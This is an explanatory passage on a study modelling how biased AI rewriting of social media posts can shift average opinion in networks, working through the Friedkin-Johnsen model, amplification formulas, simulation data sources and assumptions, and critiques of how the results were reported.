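In the model, Maria takes Ana's edited post as an accurate statement of Ana's opinion. This excludes readers who know Ana, remember her earlier posts, or recognize her original point despite the added enthusiasm. The model also assumes that when the classifiers' score changes, a reader's perception changes by the same amount. But clearer wording can raise the score, as it did for the joke about Clinton's emails, without giving a human reader any new information about the author's opinion.

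Readers in the model also don't discount posts for sounding like AI. If Maria suspected a machine had written part of what she read and ignored half of each edit, the extra shift in her opinion would fall from 0.021 to 0.0105. She might also trust such posts less overall, and give Ana and Ben less weight than people who write for themselves. The rule includes neither reaction, so if these reactions are common, the simulations overstate the drift.

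Another assumption probably works in the opposite direction. After Ana publishes a post that reads as 0.45, her opinion is still 0.4, and in the next round it depends only on her innate opinion and the people she follows. The model therefore doesn't allow for writers coming to believe the stronger version published under their name. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with a biased AI changed the opinions people expressed without their noticing.

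All users in the model update their opinions at the same time. In each round, they publish their current opinions, take in those of everyone they follow, and revise their own. Real users post at different times, and many read without ever posting. Friedkin and Johnsen described simultaneous updating as an assumption that other researchers might want to drop, and suggested that a model could instead follow a sequence of conversations between two or three people.

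The links and their weights never change either. Simulated users don't unfollow people whose posts have become irritating, and platforms don't start showing popular accounts to more people. This could matter for AI editing, because a tool that makes posts more engaging may also win them more readers. The model's developers have worked on this limitation. In *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017), Friedkin and his coauthors call the unchanging network a restrictive assumption. In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (2016), Friedkin, Jia and Bullo studied small groups that discussed one issue after another, and their theory predicts that members' influence changes along the way.

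In an appendix, Tsirtsis and colleagues drop the assumption that users' stubbornness and use of the AI stay constant. A user's stubbornness now falls as the opinions they read get further from their innate opinion, and users near either end of the scale become less likely to use the AI. The links and weights still stay fixed. Suppose Maria's stubbornness starts at 0.3 and falls by half the distance between what she reads and her innate opinion. When Ana and Ben both use the AI, that distance is 0.33, so her stubbornness drops to 0.135 and she moves to about 0.585 instead of 0.531. Some people would probably become more stubborn, not less, when everyone around them disagreed.

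The simulated users see only one another's posts. The model leaves out news, elections, court rulings and conversations at work, so any difference between a run with AI and an otherwise identical run without it must come from the AI. But the simulations can't show whether the AI's effect would be noticeable alongside everything else that changes opinions on a topic like abortion. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that future research should consider AI editing together with outside events and traditional media. Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 framework would allow this, because it lets the outside conditions that shape people's opinions change from one round to the next.

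Finally, the AI stays the same for all 100 rounds. Its developer never updates it or trains it on the posts it has helped to write, and the platform never rewrites its instructions or removes the feature. Real tools change quickly. For example, the newest model has lower reversal rates than earlier ones, and LinkedIn's button no longer exists. A constant AI is a reasonable approximation if each round represents a day, but if each represents a month, 100 rounds cover more than eight years, and a writing tool is unlikely to keep the same bias for that long.

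## Why can a small bias grow as it passes through a network?

The bias shrank in Maria's single round, so any growth has to come from later rounds, when people who have read edited posts write new drafts and the AI edits those too. Tsirtsis and colleagues calculate this growth for the simplest kind of AI transformation, one whose graph is a straight line.

### A straight-line AI transformation

The linear transformation is:

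f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

The result is a weighted average of the user's opinion, x, and a fixed neutral point, ν (the Greek letter nu). The weight on x is m, which is between 0 and 1. The made-up rule in Maria's example, f(x) = 0.9x + 0.09, is this formula with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.9.

m determines how much of any difference survives the edit. When m is 0.9, two posts that start 0.4 apart end up 0.36 apart, and a post 0.5 below the neutral point, ν, ends up 0.45 below it. If m is close to 1, the AI barely changes anything. If m were 0, every post would come out at ν, whatever its author thought.

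A neutral point isn't necessarily moderate. A neutral point of 0.9 is far to the "in favor" side, so the AI makes almost every post more favorable and pulls down only those above 0.9.

Because m is less than 1, a linear AI always makes the opinions in a network look more alike. It can't represent a tool that makes supporters sound more supportive and opponents more opposed. The fitted curves in the simulations can represent such a tool, which matters because readers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues found AI-assisted writers more extreme.

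### The invisible neighbor

With the linear transformation, the rule for updating user i's opinion becomes:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) m Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ)(1 − m) ν

The three weights add up to 1. Maria, whose stubbornness is 0.3, gives a weight of 0.3 to her innate opinion, 0.63 to the people she follows and 0.07 to the neutral point. Her new opinion is the same as before: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.63 × 0.6 + 0.07 × 0.9 = 0.531.

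This version of the sum uses Ana's and Ben's unedited opinions. Maria's opinion changes just as it would if she read their original posts and also followed a third account that always had an opinion of 0.9 and got 7% of her weight. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone in the network. The comparison depends only on the arithmetic, so the AI doesn't need to publish anything or hold an opinion.

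The neighbor's opinion never changes, which greatly increases its influence. In *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Out, Tu and colleagues (2024) added media outlets to a similar network and proved that a single outlet with a fixed opinion is much more powerful than one that updates its opinion like everyone else.

In this version of the model, links run both ways with equal strength, so the final opinions add up to the same total as the starting opinions. An outlet that adapts is included in that total, so it can raise the total of the others only by as much as its own opinion falls, which is at most 1. Among 80,000 people, that would move the average by no more than 1/80,000. An outlet with a fixed opinion has no such limit, because it can keep shifting other people's opinions while its own stays the same.

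An outlet in the model of Out and colleagues takes the same share of every user's weight, partly from what the user gives to their innate opinion and partly from what they give to their neighbors. The AI takes weight only from the neighbors, so its share is smaller for stubborn users. When m is 0.9, the neutral point gets 9% of the weight of a user whose stubbornness is 0.1, but only 1% if the stubbornness is 0.9. Readers can also stop reading a newspaper they distrust, but the AI's influence reaches them through accounts they have chosen to follow.

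### Opinions settle in one place

An equilibrium is a set of opinions that another round would leave unchanged. The first of the study's three propositions establishes that the linear model has exactly one equilibrium and that opinions always converge to it:

x̃ = (I − mC)⁻¹ [Λ x(0) + (1 − m) ν (I − Λ) **1**], where C = (I − Λ) W

x̃ lists the users' final opinions, and x(0) lists their innate opinions. Λ is a matrix, or table of numbers, with the users' stubbornness along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. W is the matrix of influence weights. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged, and **1** is a list of ones. The exponent −1 means the inverse of a matrix, and multiplying by the inverse works like dividing by the matrix.

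The proposition also gives a minimum speed at which opinions approach their final values. In each round, the largest distance between any user's current and final opinion shrinks to at most ρ times its previous size, where ρ = m × (1 − the lowest stubbornness in the network). If everyone's stubbornness is 0.3 and m is 0.9, ρ is 0.63, so less than 10% of the original distance remains after five rounds and less than 1% after ten.

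In *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), Anton Proskurnikov and Roberto Tempo describe the original Friedkin-Johnsen model as a game in which each person tries to limit both their disagreement with others and their departure from their own starting opinion. At equilibrium, people can still disagree, but nobody can reduce the total of the two by changing only their own opinion. With AI editing, people make the same compromise, but with opinions that others only appear to hold.

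The original model needs some stubbornness to guarantee a single equilibrium. According to *Opinion Dynamics*, one stubborn person is enough if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others. With a linear AI, opinions would settle even if nobody were stubborn. Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude this case, but their formula extends to it. Everyone would then end up at the neutral point, whatever they had thought at the start. Ruth and Karl, who agreed on 0.6 in DeGroot's model, would end up at 0.9 with the AI from Maria's example. An AI that made much smaller edits would also bring them to 0.9, but more slowly. In this model, only the innate opinions prevent a persistent bias, however small, from eventually determining what everyone thinks.

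### How far each user moves

The second proposition compares the equilibrium with AI, x̃, to the one the same people would reach without it, x*:

x̃ − x* = (1 − m)(I − mC)⁻¹ (I − Λ) [ν**1** − W x*]

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The brackets contain a gap for each user: the neutral point minus the average opinion that the user would read at equilibrium without AI. The formula multiplies this gap by the user's openness to influence (I − Λ) and by the strength of the AI's pull (1 − m). The remaining term, (I − mC)⁻¹, accounts for the network. It equals an endless sum:

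I + mC + (mC)² + (mC)³ + …

The first term is the AI's direct effect on a user. The second is its effect through the people the user follows, the third is its effect through the people those people follow, and so on. Each step weakens the effect because people give only part of their weight to others and the AI preserves only a share m of any difference.

Tsirtsis and colleagues write that the sign of a user's own gap determines which way that user moves. This is true if all the gaps have the same sign, but otherwise the indirect effects can outweigh the direct one. Suppose Lena follows only Omar, whose opinion would settle at 0.92 without AI. Her gap is negative because 0.92 is above the neutral point of 0.9, so the AI would make it look like 0.918. But if Omar follows people with much lower opinions, the AI's edits to their posts could raise his opinion to 0.93. Lena would then see 0.927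 and move up.

### From one edit to a lasting shift

The third proposition answers the question of growth. It compares the shift in the population's average opinion with the one-off bias, the average change that the AI makes to people's innate opinions before they influence one another. For a linear AI, the one-off bias is (1 − m) times the distance from the population's average innate opinion to the neutral point. The proposition states that:

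shift in average opinion = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

The fraction is the amplification factor. The bias grows if the factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

The result requires everyone to have the same stubbornness, λ, and every row and column in the table of influence weights to add up to 1. The rows always do, since each user divides up 100% of their attention, but the columns do only if every user receives the same total attention from others.

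Without the second condition, the average can move even with no AI. Ruth and Karl started with an average of 0.5, but when each kept a weight of 0.3 on their starting opinion, they settled at an average of about 0.56 because Karl had more influence. If everyone has equal total influence and equal stubbornness, the average without AI stays where it started, so any shift must come from the AI.

Tsirtsis and colleagues consider the second condition realistic for some networks, such as those in which each pair of friends influence each other equally. Mutual friendship doesn't guarantee equal influence, because a person with two friends might give each of them half of their attention, while one of those friends follows a hundred other people and gives back less than 1%. The condition fails on a network like Twitter, where a few accounts have a huge number of followers. The factor is therefore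 only a guide for such networks, and finding the exact result requires a simulation.

The factor comes from adding up the rounds. Let B be the one-off bias and d the amount by which the average opinion has risen so far. The average post then appears to be B + m × d above the starting average, because the AI adds its original bias and preserves a share m of the rise that has already happened. Readers give this a weight of 1 − λ, so after the next round:

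new d = (1 − λ)(B + m × old d)

In the first round, d is (1 − λ)B. Each later round adds m(1 − λ) times as much as the round before. With r standing for m(1 − λ), the total is:

(1 − λ)B × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

The sum in brackets is a geometric series. Since r is less than 1, the sum never exceeds 1 / (1 − r), however many rounds there are. Multiplying that limit by (1 − λ)B gives the formula in the proposition.

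In an invented example, with numbers that don't come from the study, everyone starts at 0.40, slightly against, and has a stubbornness of 0.3. The AI is the one from Maria's example, with m and ν both at 0.9, so the one-off bias is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.05. In the first round, everyone's posts appear to be at 0.45, and everyone moves to 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.435. In the second round, people write posts at 0.435, the AI makes them appear to be at 0.4815, and everyone moves to 0.457.

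| Round | Rise in this round | Average opinion | Total shift ÷ one-off bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0350 | 0.435 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.0221 | 0.457 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.0139 | 0.471 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.0088 | 0.480 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.0055 | 0.485 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.494 | 1.87 |
| Final level | 0 | 0.495 | 1.89 |

By the second round, the shift is larger than the one-off bias. It ends at 0.095, or 1.89 times the one-off bias, although the AI never changes any post by more than 0.05.

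### Why the drift levels off

Each round in the example adds 63% as much as the one before. The press coverage's snowball comparison therefore fits only the early rounds, when the total is still clearly growing, and even then each addition is smaller than the last.

The upward drift stops when the AI's pull equals the opposing pull of people's innate opinions. As opinion rises, the innate opinions pull back harder because people are further from them, and the AI changes posts less because people are closer to the neutral point. At 0.495, the AI adds only about 0.041 to each post, and readers give this a weight of 0.7, so the upward pull is about 0.028. The innate opinion is 0.095 lower and has a weight of 0.3, so it pulls down by about the same amount.

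Stubbornness has a large effect on where this balance falls. The following table changes only the stubbornness in the example.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Average settles at | Rounds to complete 99% of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.637 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.495 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.431 | 5 |

When stubbornness is 0.1, the same small edits move the population from slightly against to slightly in favor, but when it is 0.6, the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias. The larger shift also takes longer, because when r is high, each round adds almost as much as the one before.

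The bias grows only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. In the first round, people's attachment to their innate opinions blocks a share λ of the bias, and later rounds have to add back more than that. When m is 0.9, this happens only if λ is below about 0.47. As m approaches 1, the threshold approaches 0.5, so a linear AI can't amplify its bias in a population that gives at least half its weight to innate opinions. Whether the projected drift is larger than the original bias therefore depends heavily on how stubborn real people are.

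### A large multiple can be a small shift

The amplification factor is always less than (1 − λ) / λ. This ceiling is 2.33 for a stubbornness of 0.3 and 9 for a stubbornness of 0.1. The factor approaches the ceiling only as m approaches 1, when the AI's own bias also approaches zero. In the next table, stubbornness is again 0.3 and only the editing strength changes.

| m | One-off bias | Amplification factor | Shift in average opinion |
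|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 1.08 | 0.269 |
| 0.9 | 0.050 | 1.89 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 2.28 | 0.011 |

The shift in opinion depends on both the amplification factor and the size of the bias it multiplies. The heaviest editing has the smallest factor, 1.08, but moves opinion the most. The factor of 2.28 belongs to a shift that a survey would struggle to detect.

The shift itself also has a limit, because a linear AI can't push the average opinion past the AI's neutral point, however strongly it edits. Even if m were 0 and every post came out at 0.9, people would still give 30% of their weight to their innate opinion of 0.40, and the average would settle at 0.75.

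### What the network contributes

In the linear model, the shift grows through repeated rounds of editing and reading. The formula for the amplification factor doesn't include the number of users, followers or posts, so if the two conditions hold, the factor is the same for three friends as for a platform with a billion users. With more users, the same shift affects more people, though the "millions of interactions" in the press release by Wachter and colleagues may suggest that a larger network leads to a larger shift.

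When people differ in stubbornness, the size of the shift can depend on who reads whom. Suppose half the users in the example have a stubbornness of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, so the average is still 0.3. If everyone reads a balanced mix of both groups, the average opinion shifts by 0.095, as before. If each group reads only its own members, the less stubborn group shifts by 0.237 and the more stubborn group by 0.045. The average shift is then 0.141, about 50% larger, because the people most open to influence keep passing the bias among themselves.

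The one-off bias also depends on how far the population's average opinion starts from the neutral point, so the same AI can push two communities in opposite directions. With a neutral point of 0.9, it raises the average of a community that starts at 0.40, slightly lowers the average of one that starts at 0.95, and leaves an average of exactly 0.9 unchanged.

Individual opinions can still change when the average stays the same. Suppose a network has two equally large camps, one starting at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, and the AI's neutral point is 0.5, midway between them. Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3 and gives three-quarters of their attention to their own camp. Without AI, the camps settle at about 0.362 and 0.638. With m at 0.9, they settle at about 0.369 and 0.631. The AI brings the camps slightly closer together, but the average is 0.5 in both cases.

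## What was taken from real data in the simulations, and what was assumed?

In their simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues used real data for the AI's effect on a post and for the links between users. They assumed everything about the users themselves, including their opinions, their stubbornness and whether they use the AI.

### Where the networks come from

All three networks come from the Stanford Network Analysis Project (SNAP), which publishes network data for researchers. McAuley and Leskovec collected the data, as they describe in *Discovering Social Circles in Ego Networks* (2012), to develop a program that could sort a user's friends into "social circles", such as relatives or classmates. The data had nothing to do with opinions.

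They needed ego networks for this. An ego network consists of the contacts of one person, called the ego, and the links among those contacts. If Maria is the ego and follows Ana and Ben, her ego network shows whether Ana and Ben follow each other. It leaves out anyone Ana follows but Maria doesn't.

McAuley and Leskovec recruited ten people on Facebook, who each spent two to three hours sorting all their friends into circles. The Facebook network in the simulations therefore consists of those ten people's circles of friends. For Google Plus, they used all 133 users who had shared at least two circles and whose networks were public. For Twitter, they used the networks around 1,000 users with public lists, Twitter's version of circles. They say the samples differ in size because more data was available from some sites than from others.

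| | Twitter | Facebook | Google Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego networks collected | 1,000 | 10 | 133 |
| Users | 81,306 | 4,039 | 107,614 |
| Links | 1,768,149 | 88,234 | 13,673,453 |
| Direction of links | One-way | Two-way | One-way |
| Average number of people who influence a user | 22 | 44 | 127 |
| Average clustering coefficient | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Share of users in the largest group whose members can all influence one another, directly or through others | 84% | 100% | 65% |

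The clustering coefficient measures how often two of a user's contacts are linked to each other. The values are high, probably in part because of how McAuley and Leskovec sampled. SNAP's *Social circles* page for Google Plus offers one file that combines the links from all the ego networks. Such a file includes a link between two people only if both belong to the same ego network. As a result, the network is made up of dense clusters, and many of the accounts that a person really followed are missing.

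The Twitter sample used in the simulations is also a very small part of the platform. It has about one user for every 500 in SNAP's *Twitter follower network*, a 2010 snapshot of 41.7 million users.

The samples date from 2012 or earlier. The press release by Wachter and colleagues says the data came "from X and Facebook", but the sample shows Twitter about a decade before it became X. The release doesn't mention Google Plus, which closed to the public in 2019. X and Facebook now show people many posts from accounts they don't follow, so who follows whom is a poorer guide to what people read than it was in 2012.

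The samples are probably still realistic in some ways, such as a few accounts having a large audience and short chains of contacts connecting most users. In the Twitter sample, no two users are more than seven links apart. The samples are therefore suitable for testing whether the drift also appears in a lopsided network, where the formula for the amplification factor doesn't strictly hold, but poor for estimating how large the drift would be on X or Facebook today.

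### From links to influence

The model requires a weight for every link, but the SNAP files contain no weights and record only who follows whom. According to the file instructions on IEEE DataPort, which hosts a copy of the data, a one-way link from a to b means that a follows b. In the model, b influences a, and Facebook friends influence each other.

In the paper, Tsirtsis and colleagues specify only that every link has a positive weight and that each user's weights add up to 1. The simplest rule would be to divide attention equally, but the weights could also depend on how popular an account is or how often two people interact. Suppose Maria follows 19 friends and one celebrity. With equal weights, the celebrity gets a weight of 0.05, or 5% of her attention. If the weights depended on popularity, the celebrity might get 90%, and it would matter a great deal whether the celebrity's posts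 went through the AI.

Some users may follow nobody else in the sample. They would have no attention to divide, so the simulation needs a rule for them too. Anyone who wants to rebuild the simulations exactly would have to take both rules from the authors' published code.

### Fitting the AI transformation

The second input taken from real data is f, the AI transformation. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each topic in each of the two text collections, 14 in total, using rewrites by gemma-3-12b-it. Each human text provides one data point for the fit, with its original opinion score as x and the average score of its rewrites as y.

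They drew the curves with Nadaraya-Watson kernel regression, a method that doesn't assume a straight line or any other shape. To estimate what the AI does to an opinion of 0.4, it takes a weighted average of the rewritten scores of all the posts, with the most weight on posts whose original score was close to 0.4:

f(x) = Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h) yᵢ / Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h), where K(u) = e^(−u²/2)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the original and rewritten scores of post i. K is a bell-shaped curve that gives a post less weight the further its original score is from x. The bandwidth, h, sets how quickly the weight falls.

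Suppose there are three posts, with original scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60 and rewritten scores of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70. With a bandwidth of 0.1, their weights at 0.4 are 0.61, 1 and 0.14, and f(0.4) is about 0.46. With a bandwidth of 0.05, the middle post has most of the weight, and f(0.4) is about 0.48. A narrow bandwidth makes f follow the quirks of individual posts, while a wide one smooths out real differences. The researchers left out one post at a time, predicted its rewritten score from the others, and chose the bandwidth with the smallest errors.

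The curve describes the average edit, so in the simulations every post with the same opinion gets the same edit. Real rewrites vary a lot. In a large network, much of this variation would probably cancel out in the average opinion, but individual users would see a more erratic mix of posts than simulated users do.

More importantly, Tsirtsis and colleagues don't state in the paper whether they included posts that changed sides when they fitted the curves. They excluded these posts when they measured the average bias. Suppose the AI rewrites ten posts that scored 0.3 and six change sides, which is roughly Gemma's rate on feminism. If those six now score 0.8 and the other four 0.4, the average is 0.64 with all ten posts, but 0.40 without those six. In the first case the AI makes a typical opponent look like a supporter, while in the second it only makes the opponent look milder. A reader would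 also have to check the code for this detail.

### The simulated users

The simulation creates its users at the start of each run. It assigns each one to the "in favor" side with probability κ, the positive-leaning share, and otherwise to the "against" side. It then draws each user's innate opinion from a bell curve centered on 0.75 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, redrawing any value below 0 or above 1.

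In the main setting, κ is 0.4, so the average innate opinion is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45, slightly against. The bell curves have a spread of 0.1. If this is a standard deviation, about two-thirds of the opponents start between 0.15 and 0.35, and only about 7% of all users start between 0.4 and 0.6. (Tsirtsis and colleagues don't specify whether they mean the standard deviation or its square, the variance. If 0.1 were the variance, the two camps would overlap heavily.)

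Each user's stubbornness is also drawn from a bell curve, with an average of λ and a spread of 0.05. When λ is 0.3, about 95% of users have a value between 0.2 and 0.4, if the spread is again read as a standard deviation. The simulated population therefore has no large group of people who hardly listen to anyone, and users on both sides are equally stubborn on average.

Finally, the computer picks a fraction φ of users at random to be AI adopters. The AI edits all of their posts in all 100 rounds, and no one else's. With φ at 0.6, the Twitter network has about 48,800 adopters. The choice doesn't depend on a user's opinion, stubbornness or number of followers, so popular accounts are no more likely than others to use the AI.

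| Ingredient | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Links between users | Twitter sample in the main results; Facebook and Google Plus as checks | Data from 2012 or earlier |
| AI transformation (f) | One curve for each topic and text collection, from gemma-3-12b-it | Fitted to classifier scores of real rewrites |
| Influence weights (W) | Each user's weights add up to 1 | Assumed |
| Positive-leaning share (κ) | 0.4; varied in some simulations | Assumed |
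| Innate opinions | Centered on 0.75 or 0.25, with a spread of 0.1 | Assumed |
| Average stubbornness (λ) | 0.3; varied in some simulations | Assumed |
| Spread of stubbornness | 0.05 | Assumed |
| Adoption share (φ) | 0.6, compared with 0; varied in some simulations | Assumed |
| Time steps | 100, with no stated length in days | Assumed |
| Repetitions | 20 | Chosen by the researchers |

The version of the model in which users' behavior changes over time starts from the same numbers, but λ sets a user's highest stubbornness and 0.6 is the highest chance of using the AI. Another parameter controls how fast that chance falls as a user's opinion moves away from 0.5. If this parameter is 1, a user with an opinion of 0.25 has a chance of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. The simulation randomly redraws who uses the AI in every round. Even when the chance doesn't depend on opinion, this version therefore differs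 slightly from the main one, because every user has the AI edit about 60% of their posts instead of 60% of users having it edit all of theirs.

### Opinions placed at random

The computer assigns opinions without using the network, so like-minded users don't cluster together. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights follow, on average, the same mix of people, about 40% in favor and 60% against. By contrast, McAuley and Leskovec's method for finding circles assumes that members of a closely linked group tend to have some trait in common.

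Random placement affects which part of the AI transformation the simulation uses. With κ at 0.4 and no AI, a typical user reads posts that average about 0.45. If that user starts at 0.25 and has a stubbornness of 0.3, the first round moves them to 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.39. A user who starts at 0.75 moves to 0.54. After one round, most users are near the middle of the scale, although few started there.

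From the second round on, the AI mostly edits opinions near the middle of the scale. That part of the curve depends mainly on posts that scored close to 0.5. The classifiers were least sure which side these posts were on, but the opinions in them weren't necessarily mild. This is also where it matters most how the fit handles posts that switched sides when rewritten. If it leaves them out, a post that scored 0.45 can't contribute a rise of more than 0.05, because any larger rise would put it on the other side.

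If users clustered by opinion, more of them would stay away from the middle of the scale. If 90% of the people an opponent follows were also opponents, the posts this user reads would average 0.30, and the first round would move the user from 0.25 to 0.285 instead of 0.39. The AI would then be editing the posts of clear opponents, and the drift could be larger or smaller depending on how strongly it edits posts at that end.

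Tsirtsis and colleagues used only the links from the SNAP data, which could have supported a less random placement of starting opinions. McAuley and Leskovec also collected profile information, including political and religious affiliations on Facebook and two weeks of hashtags on Twitter. In the public Facebook files, codes replace the affiliations, so a researcher can tell whether two people share a political affiliation but not what it is. That would be enough to give people with the same affiliation similar starting opinions.

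### Rounds and repetitions

The proof that opinions settle applies only to a linear AI transformation, so the researchers had to check whether they also settle with the fitted curves. In the Twitter and Google Plus networks, some users' opinions were still changing at the end of a run unless stubbornness was high enough. In the Facebook network, individual opinions settled. The average opinion leveled off in all three networks, so the results use the average at the last of the 100 steps rather than individual users' opinions.

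The researchers ran each simulation 20 times, randomly drawing new opinions, stubbornness and adopters each time but keeping the same links and AI transformation. With 81,306 users, random differences almost cancel out, so the average innate opinion under the main settings typically varies by only about 0.001 from run to run. Close agreement between the runs therefore shows that the result doesn't depend on lucky draws, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with a different sample of Twitter users or a curve fitted to different posts.

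## How far did average opinion move in the simulations?

In the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and how far it moved depended heavily on the simulated population. They present almost all of these results as graphs and state only one size in the text, a shift of up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

### Abortion at different levels of AI use

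The study's main example is abortion, where "in favor" means support for abortion rights. The simulated users start slightly against, at an average of about 0.45. When nobody uses the AI, the average stays on the "against" side for all 100 rounds. Gemma's rewrites lean toward "in favor" on this topic, and the more users adopt the AI, the higher the average rises before it levels off.

The linear model can be used to estimate roughly how the shift grows with adoption. Suppose average opinion starts at 0.45, stubbornness is 0.3, everyone reads a representative mix of users, and the AI is the made-up one from Maria's example. The average then rises by 0.020 if 20% of users adopt the AI, 0.055 if 60% do, and 0.085 if everyone does. Adoption by 60% of users produces about 65% of the full shift because the first adopters bring opinion closer to the AI's neutral point, so later adopters add less.

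The AI changes what an adopter's readers see, not what the adopter thinks, so its effect on a simulated user's opinion depends on whether the people they follow use it. Because adopters are picked at random, users who don't use the AI drift about as much as those who do.

### Fourteen curves, one population

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran the simulation with each of the 14 fitted curves under the main settings. The long-run average opinion was positively correlated with Gemma's directional bias on the same topic, so opinion tended to end up higher when the rewrites leaned more toward "in favor".

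This correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the measured bias and the curve that drives the simulation both come from the same rewrites, so some relationship is almost guaranteed. It does show that the network didn't cancel or scramble the bias, as it could have. The directional bias is an average over all the sampled posts, but the simulated users soon gather near the middle of the scale, where the AI might have edited differently.

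The results also aren't forecasts of real opinion on each topic. Every run starts with the same kind of population, 40% in favor and 60% against, whether the topic is atheism or school uniforms. Each topic also has its own run. Gemma's rewrites favor both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the simulated users become more favorable to Clinton in one run and to Trump in another, which could hardly happen among real voters choosing between the two.

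### What "up to 8.9 times" means

In the next set of simulations, the researchers varied the average stubbornness and the positive-leaning share. For each combination, they measured the shift by subtracting the long-run average opinion without AI from the average with 60% adoption. On abortion, the shift was always toward "in favor" and was larger when users were less stubborn, as the linear model predicts. The researchers report similar results for the other topics.

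The researchers also divided each shift by the one-off bias to get the amplification ratio. The highest ratio across all the combinations they tried was 9.2 in the first version of the study and 8.9 in the revised one. Because this is a maximum, it doesn't describe a typical population.

At the maximum ratio, a one-off bias of 0.02 would become a shift of 0.178 on the scale from 0 to 1. The one-off bias that produced this ratio must have been below about 0.085, because even if everyone started on the "against" side, the average would begin at about 0.25 and could rise by at most 0.75.

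A shift of 0.178 does not mean that 17.8% of users changed sides. If every opponent moved from 0.25 to 0.428, nobody would cross the midpoint of 0.5, whereas a shift of 0.02 would move everyone across it if they all started at 0.49.

The size of the shift behind the ratio also depends on how the researchers counted users who don't adopt the AI. Their formula averages the one-off bias over all users, but they wrote it for when the AI edits everyone's posts and don't explain how they applied it when only 60% of users are adopters. Suppose the AI would raise posts by an average of 0.02 if everyone used it. A ratio of 8.9 then means a shift of 0.178 if the researchers used that figure, or 0.107 if they counted non-adopters' posts as unchanged, which lowers the one-off bias to 0.012.

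Where Tsirtsis and colleagues report the maximum amplification factor of 8.9, they don't say which settings produced it. If the AI's fitted curve were a straight line, the factor couldn't exceed 2.33 in a population with a stubbornness of 0.3. A factor of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of at most about 0.10, or about 0.06 if the one-off bias is calculated as though everyone used the AI. The maximum therefore comes from people who give very little weight to their own starting opinions, from a fitted curve that isn't a straight line, or from both.

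If the curve isn't straight, the ratio is harder to interpret. The one-off bias depends on how the AI edits innate opinions, most of which are near 0.25 or 0.75, while the long-run shift depends on how it edits opinions after people have influenced one another, when most are closer to 0.5. If the AI raised supporters' posts by 0.05 and lowered opponents' posts by 0.04, the two changes would almost cancel in a population with 45% supporters. The one-off bias would be only 0.0005, and almost any long-run shift would be many times larger.

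Ara's *How does AI manipulate us* (2026), a Catalan newspaper article, leaves out the words "up to" and presents the maximum shift, 9.2 times the original bias, as the long-term result when 60% of a network uses AI. It also puts the AI's effect on an individual text at "barely 2%", a figure that Tsirtsis and colleagues don't give in the text of their paper. A reader who multiplied the two would conclude that AI moves public opinion by 18%. The press release by Wachter and colleagues gives no figure for the drift.

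### Why nearly balanced populations moved most

Average opinion moved most when supporters and opponents were almost equal in number and the AI favored the slightly smaller side. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI as pulling the rest of the network to the minority's side.

The peak near an even split suggests that the fitted curve is steep around the midpoint, where a small difference in a user's opinion makes a large difference to how their post looks. A linear AI wouldn't produce this peak. If its neutral point is 0.9, it changes opponents' posts the most, so the largest shift occurs in the population with the fewest supporters.

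In an extreme, made-up case, an AI makes every opinion below 0.5 look like 0.3 and every opinion of 0.5 or above look like 0.9. Everyone uses it and has a stubbornness of 0.3. If all users start at 0.49, they read posts that appear to be at 0.3 and settle at 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.357. If they all start at 0.50, they settle at 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78, so a starting difference of 0.01 grows to 0.423.

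The simulated populations have two camps, but one round of averaging brings most users close to the midpoint even without AI. The AI can then move a whole camp to the other side of the midpoint.

The table shows the effect of the same made-up AI on two camps that start at exactly 0.25 and 0.75. Stubbornness is 0.25, everyone uses the AI, and everyone reads a representative mix of posts.

| Share of supporters | Average without AI | Average with AI | Shift | Shift ÷ one-off bias |
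|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.053 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.450 | 0.518 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| 46% | 0.480 | 0.552 | 0.072 | 0.75 |
| 48% | 0.490 | 0.798 | 0.308 | 3.14 |
| 60% | 0.550 | 0.813 | 0.263 | 2.39 |
| 80% | 0.650 | 0.838 | 0.188 | 1.44 |

With 46% supporters, opponents reach 0.4945 after the first round and stay below the midpoint. With 48%, they reach 0.5035, so in the second round the AI makes all their posts look like 0.9, and everyone moves up sharply. As the share of supporters rises further, the shift shrinks because the population starts closer to its final level. The shift is largest just below an even split, as in the simulations, and the ratio there exceeds 3, the maximum for a linear AI at this level of stubbornness.

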